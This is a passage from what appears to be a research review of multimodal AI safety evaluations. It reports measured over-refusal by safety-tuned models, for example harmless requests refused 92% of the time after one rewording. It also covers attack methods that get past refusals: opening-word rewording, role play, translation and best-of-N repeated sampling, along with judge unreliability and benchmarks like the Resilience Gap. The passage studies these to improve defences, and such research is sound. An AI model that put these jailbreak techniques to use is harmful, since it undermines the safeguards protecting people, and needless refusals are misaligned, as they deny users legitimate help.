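Changes in the gap between text and image results are more reliable, because the same people rated both and a strict panel would raise both rates. GPT-4o's ASR was 22 points higher with text than with images. For GPT-5, the two rates differ by about 1 point, whether twelve raters are counted or nine. Pixtral's gap grew from 2 points to 10. A modality gap measured on one release therefore does not reliably predict the gap in the next.

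### The same scenarios in Spanish

For the May study, two native speakers translated all 363 scenarios into Mexican Spanish and a third checked the result. The four newer models answered in each language, and nine native speakers rated the responses in their own language, for a total of 52,272 ratings. The ASRs, in per cent, were:

| Model | English, with image | English, text only | Spanish, with image | Spanish, text only |
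|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 10.5 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 | 18.6 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 45.5 | 55.4 | 30.7 | 33.3 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.9 | 30.5 | 34.8 | 36.4 |

Pixtral Large changed most, with its overall ASR falling from 50.5% in English to 32.0% in Spanish. Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2% to 35.6%, so it replaced Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model. Ford and colleagues note that no single correction factor applied to the English scores could produce this reversal.

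The difference between Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni clearly depends on the language. Which model is worse reverses in Spanish, but that reversal could be due to chance. Ford and colleagues report narrow intervals, but their statistical model has no term for the individual response, so it treats nine ratings of one bad answer almost as nine separate pieces of evidence. With the 726 responses as the unit instead, Qwen Omni's 3.6-point lead in Spanish is only about 1.4 standard errors. The shift between the two models, with one falling 18.5 points and the other rising 4.4, is more than six standard errors.

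Nobody scored both languages, so differences between the languages could also reflect differences between raters. Ford and colleagues argue that lenient Mexican raters would have lowered every model's score, whereas Claude's stayed the same and Qwen Omni's rose. This assumes that raters are equally lenient with all models. The three extra US raters were not, and leaving them out lowered GPT-5's rate by more than 8 points but Qwen Omni's by less than 3. A similar difference between raters could explain GPT-5's 7-point drop in Spanish, though Pixtral Large's 18.5-point drop is harder to explain this way.

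Ford and colleagues' main claim is that the effect of language depends on the type of attack. They report that attacks relying on wording, such as role play, became less effective in Spanish, while attacks using a harmful picture became more effective. They infer that the two kinds of attack exploit separate weaknesses.

The overall rates give little support to the claimed increase, which concerns only the 63 scenarios with a harmful picture. From English to Spanish, average ASR fell by 5.7 points for text-only prompts and by 4.1 points for prompts with images.

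The figures for wording also mean something narrower than the text suggests. Ford and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.45 for role play, as if the odds of success had fallen by more than half. Their appendix compares each strategy with another strategy, adding irrelevant noise to the prompt. In English, role play's log-odds were 1.165 above those of added noise, and in Spanish 0.375 above. The difference is −0.79, and

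e^(−0.79) ≈ 0.45

So the 0.45 measures how much effectiveness role play lost relative to added noise, not how much its own success changed. The published ratios for the other four strategies fit the same calculation. The 1.58 for harmful pictures probably also compares them with another type of image prompt. If so, these attacks may not have become more effective.

The proposed explanation is that developers train refusal mainly on feedback about English, so models are tuned to the persuasive patterns of English. But this training could equally produce the opposite result, because a model that has learned to recognise manipulation in English might miss it in Spanish. Ford and colleagues cite work in which translating harmful requests into less common languages made attacks more successful. They also acknowledge that a translated role play may be less persuasive than one written in Spanish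 from the start. The data show that language matters for some of these models, but they don't establish why.

### The Resilience Gap

A fixed set of prompts can also show how much safety a system loses when somebody attacks it. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes shared AI benchmarks, released a draft test of this kind, version 0.5, in October 2025. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define its main measure as

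Resilience Gap = safe rate in normal use − safe rate under attack

where the safe rate is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's safety rules. If a system responds safely to 90% of the ordinary prompts and to 65% of the attack versions, its gap is 25 points.

The text track starts from 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of harm. A program applies every attack tactic to every prompt, and the same language model judges the responses in both conditions. The image track uses the 400 English prompts of *MSTS* (2025), whose text and picture are dangerous only in combination, such as a photograph of bleach with a question about whether to drink it.

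| Track | Systems | Safe rate, normal use (%) | Safe rate, under attack (%) | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 39 | 79.9 | 60.1 | 19.8 |
| Text with image | 5 | 83.3 | 58.0 | 25.3 |

None of the 39 text systems kept its baseline score under attack. On the benchmark's coarser five-grade scale, four kept their grade, 29 fell by one grade, and six fell by two. In the image track, one of the five systems scored better under attack, and two kept their grade.

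The tracks differ in their prompts, systems and tactics, so the larger average gap with images doesn't show that images make systems easier to attack. The image track used only two tactics, and one of them worked every time on one system and never on another, so the average depends heavily on which five systems were included. *MSTS* has a text-only equivalent of every image prompt, which would allow a fairer comparison, but the image track does not use them.

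A small gap is a good result only if the system is also safe, as with the consistency score in Omni-SafetyBench. For sexual content, the average gap in the text track was 6.4 points, but the systems responded safely to only 59% of the ordinary prompts.

The judge is a more serious problem. On a set of 921 responses with known labels, adapted to the attack tactics, it passed 17.1% of the violating responses as safe and marked 29.7% of the safe ones as violating. If s is the true safe rate under attack, the judge would report

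0.703 × s + 0.171 × (1 − s)

For the reported rate of 60.1%, s is about 81%. The same error rates can't apply to ordinary prompts, because even a perfectly safe system would then score only 70.3%, and the average baseline was 79.9%. The judge must therefore wrongly flag safe responses less often on ordinary prompts than on attacks, and that difference alone produces a gap in scores. The true baseline could be anywhere up to 100%, so the true average gap could be nearly as large as the reported one or much smaller.

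That calculation assumes errors on the labelled set are typical of all 39 systems. Goel and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than they would accept for a full release, but they use the same judge in both conditions to make the two rates comparable. This works only if its errors are the same in both conditions. For the image track, they report lower error rates, 5.5% and 9.0%, but only on ordinary prompts.

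Version 0.5 also can't show whether a model family is improving, because it covers only models whose weights are public and doesn't name them. Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. MLCommons' undated overview page for the benchmark still gives the result for 39 models and lists bringing the image track up to the text track's standard among its future tasks.

### What a comparison between releases needs

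Having the same raters score old and new responses could make comparisons between releases more reliable. In the Appen study, some of the second panel could have rated a sample of the old responses from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, unlabelled and mixed in with the new ones. If they had scored the old responses as harshly as the new ones, much of the apparent rise would have come from the raters. This check would have required only the saved responses, not access to the old models.

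The same test applies to system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. If the prompts, the judge or the definition of a violation has changed since the previous card, the developer needs to score the older model again under the new conditions and report both results, along with how often the models refuse harmless requests in the same channels.

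## What safety fine-tuning contributes to the inconsistency

Qwen3-VL 8B reacted strongly to a blank image and its predecessor did not, but comparing releases can't show whether safety fine-tuning caused the difference. A cleaner test would measure how much a single model's refusals vary across the same set of inputs before and after safety fine-tuning. If they varied more afterwards, the tuning would have caused some of the inconsistency. If the variation were unchanged, the tuning would have failed to remove it. The tuning could also reduce the variation for some inputs and increase it for others.

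A test of whether safety fine-tuning contributes to the inconsistency needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones. It should also account for the fact that a model that never refuses is consistent in that respect, so any tuning that teaches it to refuse makes inconsistency possible.

No study appears to have run this test with repeated adversarial images, or with audio recordings. The closest studies vary the wording of the request, whether an image is included, or the form of the answer.

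### Refusal learned from the wrong feature

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Mirage*, varied the wording. Their paper first appeared in March 2025, and they have since revised it. They fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 on VLGuard, a widely used safety dataset with about 2,000 harmful examples and 1,000 harmless ones, each combining text and an image. The harmful examples come with refusals and the harmless ones with answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to minimise

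loss = loss on harmful examples + γ × loss on harmless examples

where γ sets the weight of the harmless ones. This formula rewards refusing the right requests, whatever the model bases its refusals on. Any feature that separates the two groups will lower the loss, including the word a question starts with.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless questions, and 800 of the harmless ones but only 100 of the harmful ones start with the same word. A model that answered every question starting with that word and refused the rest would get 1,700 of the 2,000 right (85%) without using any other part of the question.

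In the VLGuard dataset, more than 80% of the harmless questions begin with the same word, and another word begins only harmful questions. Chen and colleagues use the term "spurious correlation" for the link this bias creates between refusal and an irrelevant feature such as the opening word.

The researchers tested whether the model had learned to associate a request's opening word with answering or refusing. They reworded harmful test requests to open with a word that the training data linked to answers, and harmless ones to open with a word linked to refusals, keeping the subject of each request the same. The table shows the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B on VLGuard's test questions, in per cent.

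| Version of the model | ASR, original wording | ASR, one rewording | ASR, any of three rewordings | Benign refusals, original wording | Benign refusals, one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 64 | 74 | 90 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Unsafe examples filtered out of ordinary training | 66 | 75 | 91 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safety data mixed into ordinary training | 0.2 | 25 | 55 | 4.5 | 92 |
| Safety data added afterwards | 0.2 | 25 | 47 | 2.7 | 91 |
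| Unlearning (NPO) | 2.5 | 7.0 | 13 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Unlearning (RMU) | 1.3 | 5.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 7.6 |

Safety tuning created the inconsistency on harmless requests. The untuned model almost never refused them in either wording, but the model with safety data mixed into its training refused 4.5% in the original wording and 92% after one rewording.

For harmful requests, tuning lowered the attack success rate for both wordings but widened the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 24. If the test set had 442 requests, which would fit the percentages, the model with mixed-in data gave one harmful answer to the original wording and 109 to the rewording. "Mirage" is too strong a word for this result, because after one rewording the tuned model still gave harmful answers only a third as often as the untuned one.

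Chen and colleagues emphasise the larger increase in attack success with three rewordings, but some of that increase comes from the extra attempts, because they compare the success rate over three attempts (ASR@3) with the rate for a single attempt. However, they also found that repeated paraphrases without the chosen opening had little effect on the tuned model.

The judge is a weaker point because it assessed whether a response was relevant to the request and the image, not whether it was harmful. Any relevant response that wasn't a refusal counted as a successful attack, so even a detailed warning about the dangers could count. The benign refusal rates don't have this problem.

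Two further checks support the idea that the opening matters. When the researchers replaced the opening word with a blank placeholder, the probability of refusal rose for reworded harmful requests and fell for reworded harmless ones. They also tested a LLaVA model that its developers had tuned on a different dataset, SPA-VL. The word that had led the VLGuard models to answer raised this model's refusals of harmless requests from about 39% to 79%. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the training data, not the word itself.

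The explanation for SPA-VL is less convincing for harmful requests. Chen and colleagues raised that model's attack success rate from about 12% to nearly 30% by using a word that was rare in the training data, and they suggest that the unfamiliar phrasing disrupted what the model had learned. If both common and rare words can weaken refusal, the theory needs to predict which words will do so.

An optimised attack did less damage than these plain rewordings. Adding a 20-token string optimised to produce compliance to the harmful requests raised the ASR of the model with mixed-in data to only 5.5%. But the researchers had optimised the string on the untuned model, using a single request and image, so a better-targeted attack might do much more damage.

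Prompt wording also affects newer models. D'Incà and colleagues report that a neutral prompt lowered refusal rates on MM-SafetyBench in every model they tested, but they did not compare this result with the same models before safety tuning.

### Unlearning instead of teaching refusals

Chen and colleagues propose fixing this with machine unlearning, a family of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. They adapted two of these methods from language models.

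The better-performing one, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), starts from harmful requests paired with harmful answers that the original model gave. A second model selects the most harmful answer to each. Training then changes the activations that these examples produce in a few of the model's early layers, by minimising

average of ‖h(x) − c·v‖²

where h(x) stands for the activations for example x, v is a random vector and c is a scaling factor. This pushes the activations for harmful material towards a meaningless point, so that later layers have little to build a useful answer on.

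This could damage the model's other abilities if applied alone, so the researchers also trained on harmless examples, using the ordinary training loss and a penalty for any change in the activations from those of the original model. They found that using only the unlearning method's own penalty often made training unstable.

The other version, negative preference optimisation (NPO), makes harmful examples less probable than they were under the original model. If π(x) is the current probability and π₀(x) the original one, the loss is

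−(2/β) × log σ( −β × log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) )

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and β is 0.6. At the start π equals π₀ and the loss is 2.31. By the time the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the loss is 0.20 and there is little left to gain, which limits how far the training pushes the model.

Neither RMU nor NPO needs refusals as labels. For harmful examples, RMU pushes the model's activations toward a random vector and NPO lowers the probability of the harmful response, so neither trains the model to apologise when a prompt opens a certain way. But researchers still have to sort the examples into harmful and harmless, and a prompt's opening word still predicts its group. A model could therefore learn to scramble its activations in response to that word. Some shortcut probably remains, because one rewording raised refusals of benign prompts from 1.3% to 7.6%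 with RMU and from 2.5% to 12% with NPO.

RMU had little effect on ordinary ability, lowering accuracy on four standard image question-answering tests by between 0.1 and 1.8 points. On SPA-VL, which was not part of the training data, the RMU model refused 18% of harmless requests in their original wording, compared with 15% for the untuned model and 69% for the model with mixed-in data.

However, the unlearned models often avoid harm by giving irrelevant answers. The RMU model gave irrelevant answers to 94% of harmful requests in their original wording and refused only 5%. The benign refusal rate counts only refusals, so it would not show whether the model also gave irrelevant answers to reworded harmless requests. The accuracy tests would detect a general decline, but they don't contain those requests. Showing that unlearning fixes the inconsistency would require reporting how many reworded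 harmless requests received a correct answer.

### Blank and altered images after safety tuning

The reaction to blank images may also come partly from safety data. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* tested two models after tuning on VLGuard, using harmless requests with a related photograph, with a white image and with no image. The benign refusal rates, in per cent, were:

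| Tuned model | Related image | White image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 33 | 42 | 18 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 43 | 49 | 38 |

Before the tuning, both models had answered more than 99% of these requests acceptably with the related image, so the tuning must have caused nearly all the refusals in that column. The study doesn't give the untuned models' rates for the other two columns. It attributes the refusals to excessive caution about images. That explanation fits Qwen2-VL well, but InternVL2.5 refused 38% of the requests even without an image, so most of its caution wasn't specific to images.

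Chen and colleagues added noise, blur or colour changes to VLGuard's images and found almost no effect on the tuned LLaVA models. Each tuned or unlearned model's ASR and benign refusal rate stayed within about 1 point of its results on the original images, and the models responded just as strongly to the question's opening. These were ordinary distortions rather than adversarial ones, and the researchers did not test the untuned model on them, so the results don't show whether tuning made the models stable against such changes.

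### Short refusals against reasoned answers

Better training data might avoid these problems. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* argues that VLGuard's labels are at fault because most of its refusals are brief and start with an apology. The researchers replaced them with answers that first explain what makes the combination of text and image unsafe. They also built the multi-image dataset described earlier, whose labels contain reasoning about what the images show, followed by a response.

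The models were tested on MSSBench, which pairs the same innocent question with an image that makes it safe to answer or one that makes it dangerous. The table gives InternVL2.5 8B's percentage accuracy in each situation, with the average of the two in the last column.

| Safety training | Safe situation | Dangerous situation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 3.0 | 51.3 |
| VLGuard, short refusals | 63.3 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
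| VLGuard, reasoned answers | 88.3 | 35.4 | 61.9 |
| Multi-image data, reasoned answers | 87.7 | 40.0 | 63.8 |
| Multi-image data, answers starting with an apology | 43.7 | 72.7 | 58.2 |
| Multi-image questions rewritten as text only | 99.0 | 14.7 | 56.8 |

The labels clearly affect accuracy, since rewriting the reasoned answers to start with an apology, with the same questions and images, halved it in safe situations. But a model that answered every question, or warned about every question, would average 50%, and against that baseline the reasoned labels improved VLGuard very little. They mostly shifted the model from refusing too much to answering too much. The multi-image data added another 2 points.

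This average may understate the benefit. The researchers found that MSSBench marks some useful answers as wrong because they include a warning. One such answer gives tennis advice and mentions the young child in the picture.

Results on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, favour training with reasoning more strongly. The untuned InternVL2.5 refused 6% of the requests, the version tuned on VLGuard refused 87%, and the version given multi-image training with reasoning refused 20%. The multi-image training also cut the attack success rate on the training dataset's own easy test from 80% to 0.2%, but the same procedure generated both the training and test requests.

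*MSR-Align* (2025), which introduces another dataset whose labels include reasoning, reports that tuning on it improves safety more than tuning on VLGuard or SPA-VL, without reducing general reasoning ability. But reasoning does not reliably prevent false refusals. *Think in Safety* (2025) has a model write out its reasoning from an image's caption, the question and a set of safety rules. The rules include a category for sensitive requests that deserve a careful answer. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a test of this method on a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL 8B. In that test, refusals on MOSSBench rose from 21% to 64%, compared with 95% after tuning on VLGuard.

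Safety training can also make text-only models refuse more benign requests. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two safety-training methods designed for reasoning models raised the refusal rate on benign requests from 1.6% to 41% with one method and 36% with the other.

Training models to refuse can also produce contradictory responses. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied questions that an image doesn't contain enough information to answer. Further training increased refusals more than prompt instructions did, but some responses declined to answer and also attempted to. The questions were harmless, so the result concerns how models learn to refuse rather than how they handle dangerous requests.

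### Safety data in one form

*Visual Grounding Safety* provides the closest available result to a proper before-and-after test. It fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on different mixtures of safety data and repeated its test on the same pairs of prompts, each consisting of a question to answer in words and an instruction to point. The table shows results for VLSU, 659 items in which the picture is harmless on its own but the combined request is not. The MOSSBench column shows how often the model refused harmless requests. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points.

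| Safety data used in tuning | Refusals, answer in words | Refusals, pointing | Gap | Benign refusals, MOSSBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0 | 9.7 | 68.3 | 15.3 |
| Questions to answer in words only | 86.5 | 1.8 | 84.7 | 27.3 |
| Pointing instructions only | 95.6 | 94.2 | 1.4 | 55.0 |
| Both | 92.9 | 96.5 | −3.6 | 24.7 |

Fine-tuning on safety data that contained only questions to answer in words made the model refuse more of those questions and fewer pointing instructions, so the gap between the two refusal rates grew. The gap also widened on the study's other two datasets, by about 15 points on one and 20 on the other. The model's score on an ordinary pointing test hardly changed, so a change in its ability to point can't explain this. When the training data included both questions and pointing instructions, the gap almost disappeared on VLSU.

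Safety tuning can increase or reduce the same inconsistency in the same model, depending on which forms of request the safety data contains. This supports the idea that a model trained to refuse one form of request will not necessarily refuse another, though the study varied the form of the answer and not the image.

Even the mixed training reduced the problem unevenly. On a set of requests about robots, unlike any in the safety data, the tuned model refused 97% of the pointing instructions that would harm a person, but only 64% of those that would damage property and 59% of those that would damage the robot.

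A more direct approach is to train for consistency itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that trains a model to give the same response to a disguised request as it gave to the plain version. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies a later version of the method to 100 harmful requests and their disguised variants. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) targets shortcuts, particularly those based on individual words and formatting, and reports better safety with fewer false refusals. All three work with text, and *DeShortcut-Align* leaves open whether its results extend to multimodal models.

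Training a model to respond consistently to reworded requests may not make it respond consistently when the image changes. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) reports that, on ordinary visual tasks, training Qwen2.5-VL 7B on altered instructions made it more robust to rewording, but it became more robust to altered images only after training on altered images. If refusal works the same way, safety data would need to pair each request with many different images.

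Randomness in training also adds some inconsistency. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained image-generating models to refuse requests for pictures of feet, repeating the training with three random seeds. The models refused most requests that used the ordinary word, but only one ever refused when the request used a rare expression for feet. Refusal rates differed considerably between runs of the same training procedure, so a change measured before and after a single tuning run could be due to chance rather than the method.

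### Fine-tuning that comes after safety training

Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular use, which can undo some of its safety training. Gulati and Raval (2026) tested an extreme case in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* by training Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples, each pairing a photograph of a face with a leading question and a racially stereotyped answer.

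They then asked the model 150 text questions and 250 ordinary questions about photographs, all on unrelated subjects. A judge scored three responses to each question for "misalignment" from 0 (none) to 100, and they kept the highest score.

The training method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of added ones. A number called the rank determines how many there are. The average scores were:

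| Model | Text questions | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned, rank 8 | 1.2 | 39.1 |
| Fine-tuned, rank 128 | 41.2 | 70.7 |

A developer who tested the rank-8 model only on text would have found almost nothing wrong. Keeping the worst of three responses raises the scores but does not create the pattern. When the three scores are averaged instead, the rank-128 model still scores 55.2 on questions about images, and the gap between text and images remains at every rank.

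Gulati and Raval also report large damage when only 10% of the training examples are harmful. That result needs checking, because they give the same score and margin of error (39.12 ± 1.51) for this model as for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful examples.

Neither attempted repair fully worked. Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated field lowered the rank-128 model's score from 70.7 to 40.8. Subtracting the average change in activations caused by the harmful training instead lowered the score to 50.4 at best, and doing so at a different layer left it at 69.1.

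The score measures more than lost safety. One response that received 95 described a skydiving scene unrelated to the picture. This looks like a failure of perception at least as much as a harmful answer. The test questions were harmless, so the results don't show how often the model would refuse a harmful request.

These results also don't show that image questions generally reveal damage that text questions miss. The text and image questions were different, and every harmful training example included a photograph. The questions about photographs were therefore more like the training data, which alone could explain why the model behaved worse on them. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could train a second copy of the model on the same stereotyped answers, with written descriptions in place of the photographs, and then ask both copies the same questions with and without images.

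## How much changes with another run or another judge

Many of the studies above asked a model each question once and had a single judge label the answer. Some answers would change on a second run, and a second judge would label some of the same answers differently. Most of the evidence on both effects comes from text-only tests, so it can only suggest what to expect with images and audio.

### The same request twenty times

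In *The Instability of Safety*, first released in December 2025, Larsen (2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

The Safety Stability Index (SSI) of a request is the share of its answers that received the most common label:

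SSI = count of the most common label / number of answers

One request for copyrighted material produced 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its SSI is 11/20, or 0.55. If all 20 answers have the same label, the SSI is 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if its SSI is below 0.8.

A high SSI doesn't mean that a model is safe, because a model that always complied would also score 1. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average SSI (0.965) but the lowest refusal rate (78.5%). Qwen3 8B refused most often (92.5%) and tied for the lowest SSI (0.938).

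Larsen also counts the requests that flipped, meaning their answers did not all get the same label. The table gives the percentage that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1.0 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

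Over all 20 answers, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. More answers give more chances for one to differ, so flip rates are comparable only between studies with the same number of runs.

Between 5% and 12% of requests still flipped at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. One likely reason is that graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the requests.

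The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to the answers for 9 of them (5.8%). If that rate applied to all 876 requests, the judge alone would produce about 51 of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0. This is a rough guess, since identical answers may be easier or harder to label than others. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of the 643 requests with identical answers.

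Much of the instability came from copyright requests. On Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, or about 100 of the roughly 125 unstable requests across all subjects. (Adding the figures for hacking and misinformation gives 132, so either some requests belong to two categories or one of the figures is wrong.) None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable. A flip rate can therefore reflect a model's uncertainty about reproducing protected text more than its uncertainty about giving dangerous help.

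Larsen recommends at least three answers per request. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label across five answers in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But the majority label is a lenient standard for safety, because a request that the model refuses four times out of five is labeled a refusal even though an attacker would succeed after a few attempts.

A model's attack success rate (ASR) can stay nearly the same between runs even when its responses to many individual requests change. Suppose a model always refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests and answers each of the other 20 half the time. Its ASR averages 10% and typically varies by only √(20 × 0.25), or about 2.2 points, from run to run. Yet about 10 requests would switch between refusal and answer from one run to the next. Many more of Qwen3-VL's individual responses could therefore have changed between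 collections than the small drift in its text-only refusal rate, mentioned earlier, suggests. The eight flips in each direction when Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text may also be random variation between runs.

Repeating the training adds further variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that a text model's results on a safety benchmark varied surprisingly after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning setup. A difference between two models that were each fine-tuned once may therefore come from details of that setup rather than from the training data.

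### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

Attack results may not repeat either. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at the chip company Qualcomm, describe in *The Great Pretender* a prompt that worked in only 5 of 10 attempts, although the attack that produced it had a published ASR of 80%. They propose counting an attack as successful only if a judge returns k harmful verdicts in a row. If each verdict is harmful with probability p, then

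chance that all k verdicts are harmful = p^k

If the judge labels an answer harmful 90% of the time, it would give that label in ten checks in a row only 35% of the time.

The researchers tested four text attacks on five open models, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail model, as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they compared, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

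With the judge's temperature at 0, the attack success rate (ASR) did not fall. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that the drop comes entirely from randomness in the judge. The constant ASR also suggests that the judge was labelling the same answers each time, because new answers would probably have changed at least a few verdicts. If so, the drop shows how consistently the judge labels an answer, not how reliably the attack works.

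The judge's temperature can greatly affect the verdicts. For one attack, the judge gave ten harmful verdicts in a row in 86% of cases at temperature 0 and in 32% at temperature 1.

These figures are imprecise. The main text describes 10 prompts, each tested with five seeds, but the margins of error in the appendix are for 1,000 prompts. Almost all the reported percentages are even numbers, which is consistent with 50 cases worth 2 points each. With 50 independent cases, an ASR of 80% would have a standard error of nearly 6 points. The actual error is probably larger because the five results for each prompt are not independent.

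The researchers also sent 20 harmless prompts to two hosted Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they also tested with blank images. Different wording doesn't necessarily turn a refusal into an answer, but a single run of such a model is only one sample, even at temperature 0.

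### Repeated runs with images and audio

The multimodal studies discussed earlier give only partial evidence about repeated runs. Monteuuis and colleagues leave adversarial images and audio to future work. Larsen tested one model that accepts images, Gemma 3 12B, but only on text.

Gulati and Raval collected three answers to each question about a photograph. Their most heavily altered model had a misalignment score of 70.7 when they used the highest of the three scores and 55.2 when they used the average. The 15-point gap means that scores for the same question and photograph often differed considerably, though the difference could come from the model or the judge.

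For audio, the closest result is the survey's rise in average ASR from 7.1% for one neutral recording to 45.8% for the best of 20 spoken versions. The survey did not try the original recording 20 times to measure the effect of repetition alone. If each attempt had an independent 7.1% chance of success, 77% of requests would succeed at least once in 20 attempts. If the same requests always succeeded and the rest always failed, the rate would stay at 7.1%. Repetition alone could therefore explain all of the increase or none of it.

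### The same average, different risks

ASR@k, the share of requests that get at least one harmful answer in k attempts, depends heavily on how the chance of success varies between requests. An average does not show that variation, which explains the gap between 7.1% and 77%.

Suppose that every request has a 5% chance of success on each attempt. Then

ASR@100 = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Now suppose the chance of success differs between requests but still averages 5%. A Beta distribution, whose average is α / (α + β), is a convenient way to describe these chances. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, about 70% of requests have less than a 0.1% chance of success, while nearly 4% have more than a 50% chance.

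The requests most likely to succeed usually do so early, so the ones that remain are increasingly resistant. Among requests that have failed m − 1 times, the average chance of success on attempt m is 0.05/m. The share that fails every time is therefore

(1 − 0.05/1) × (1 − 0.05/2) × … × (1 − 0.05/k)

For k = 100 this is 0.77, so ASR@100 is 23%.

| Attempts | Every request at 5% | Chances follow Beta(0.05, 0.95) |
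|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 31% |

A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these two models. With 100 attempts at each request, an attacker could get the first model to comply with almost all of them and the second with less than a quarter.

Larsen's results look much more like the second case. Across the four models, about 6% of answers complied fully. If every request had the same 6% chance on each attempt, about 72% of model-request combinations would have produced at least one fully compliant answer in 20 attempts. Only 13% did. For half of those, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average.

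### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testing every request 1,000 times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that predicts the result from fewer attempts. (They are a different group from the one that studied emotional speech.) SABER makes n attempts at each request, finds the Beta distribution that best fits the numbers of successes, and extrapolates to N attempts. Its main formula is

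ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

where ASR@n is the rate observed so far. A small α means that many requests have a very low chance of success, so the ASR rises slowly. In the example above, α is 0.05 and ASR@10 is 13.8%. The formula then predicts an ASR@100 of 1 − 0.862 × 0.1^0.05, or 23.2%, compared with the exact 23.0%.

The researchers tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, with three text attacks, two models and two judges. Their predictions of ASR@1000 (the attack success rate within 1,000 attempts), made from 100 attempts per request, were off by 1.66 points on average and by 6 points at worst. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, was off by 12 points on average. It fails because it assigns a zero chance to any request with no successes in 100 attempts. If the true chance is 1 in 500 per attempt, at least one of 1,000 attempts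 would succeed 86% of the time.

Comparing attacks on a single attempt can also give the wrong ranking. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text started out behind one that uses a specially trained model, but overtook it after 15 attempts. By 1,000 attempts it led 93% to 75%.

SABER relies on a Beta distribution fitting the data. Under that distribution, every request eventually succeeds if the attacker tries often enough. If a model never answers some requests, the real ASR levels off below 100%, while the predicted ASR keeps rising towards it. In the main comparisons, the tests extrapolated by a factor of ten or less, so they provide little evidence of how well SABER would predict the ASR at a million attempts from data on a hundred. The tests also used only text. The same calculation would work for images or recordings, but researchers would have to refit the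 distribution for each channel.

The larger problem is that SABER predicts what the judge will count as harmful, including answers it flags by mistake. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, independently each time. After 100 attempts at each request, the judge would have flagged at least one answer for 63% of requests.

### When judges do little better than chance

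In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic judges recognise harmful answers to attacks. They gave four open text models 100 HarmBench requests, both in plain form and using four kinds of attack. An automatic judge called StrongREJECT flagged the answers it rated harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers.

The labels ran from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid others to label the rest. They reviewed 90 of the paid labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

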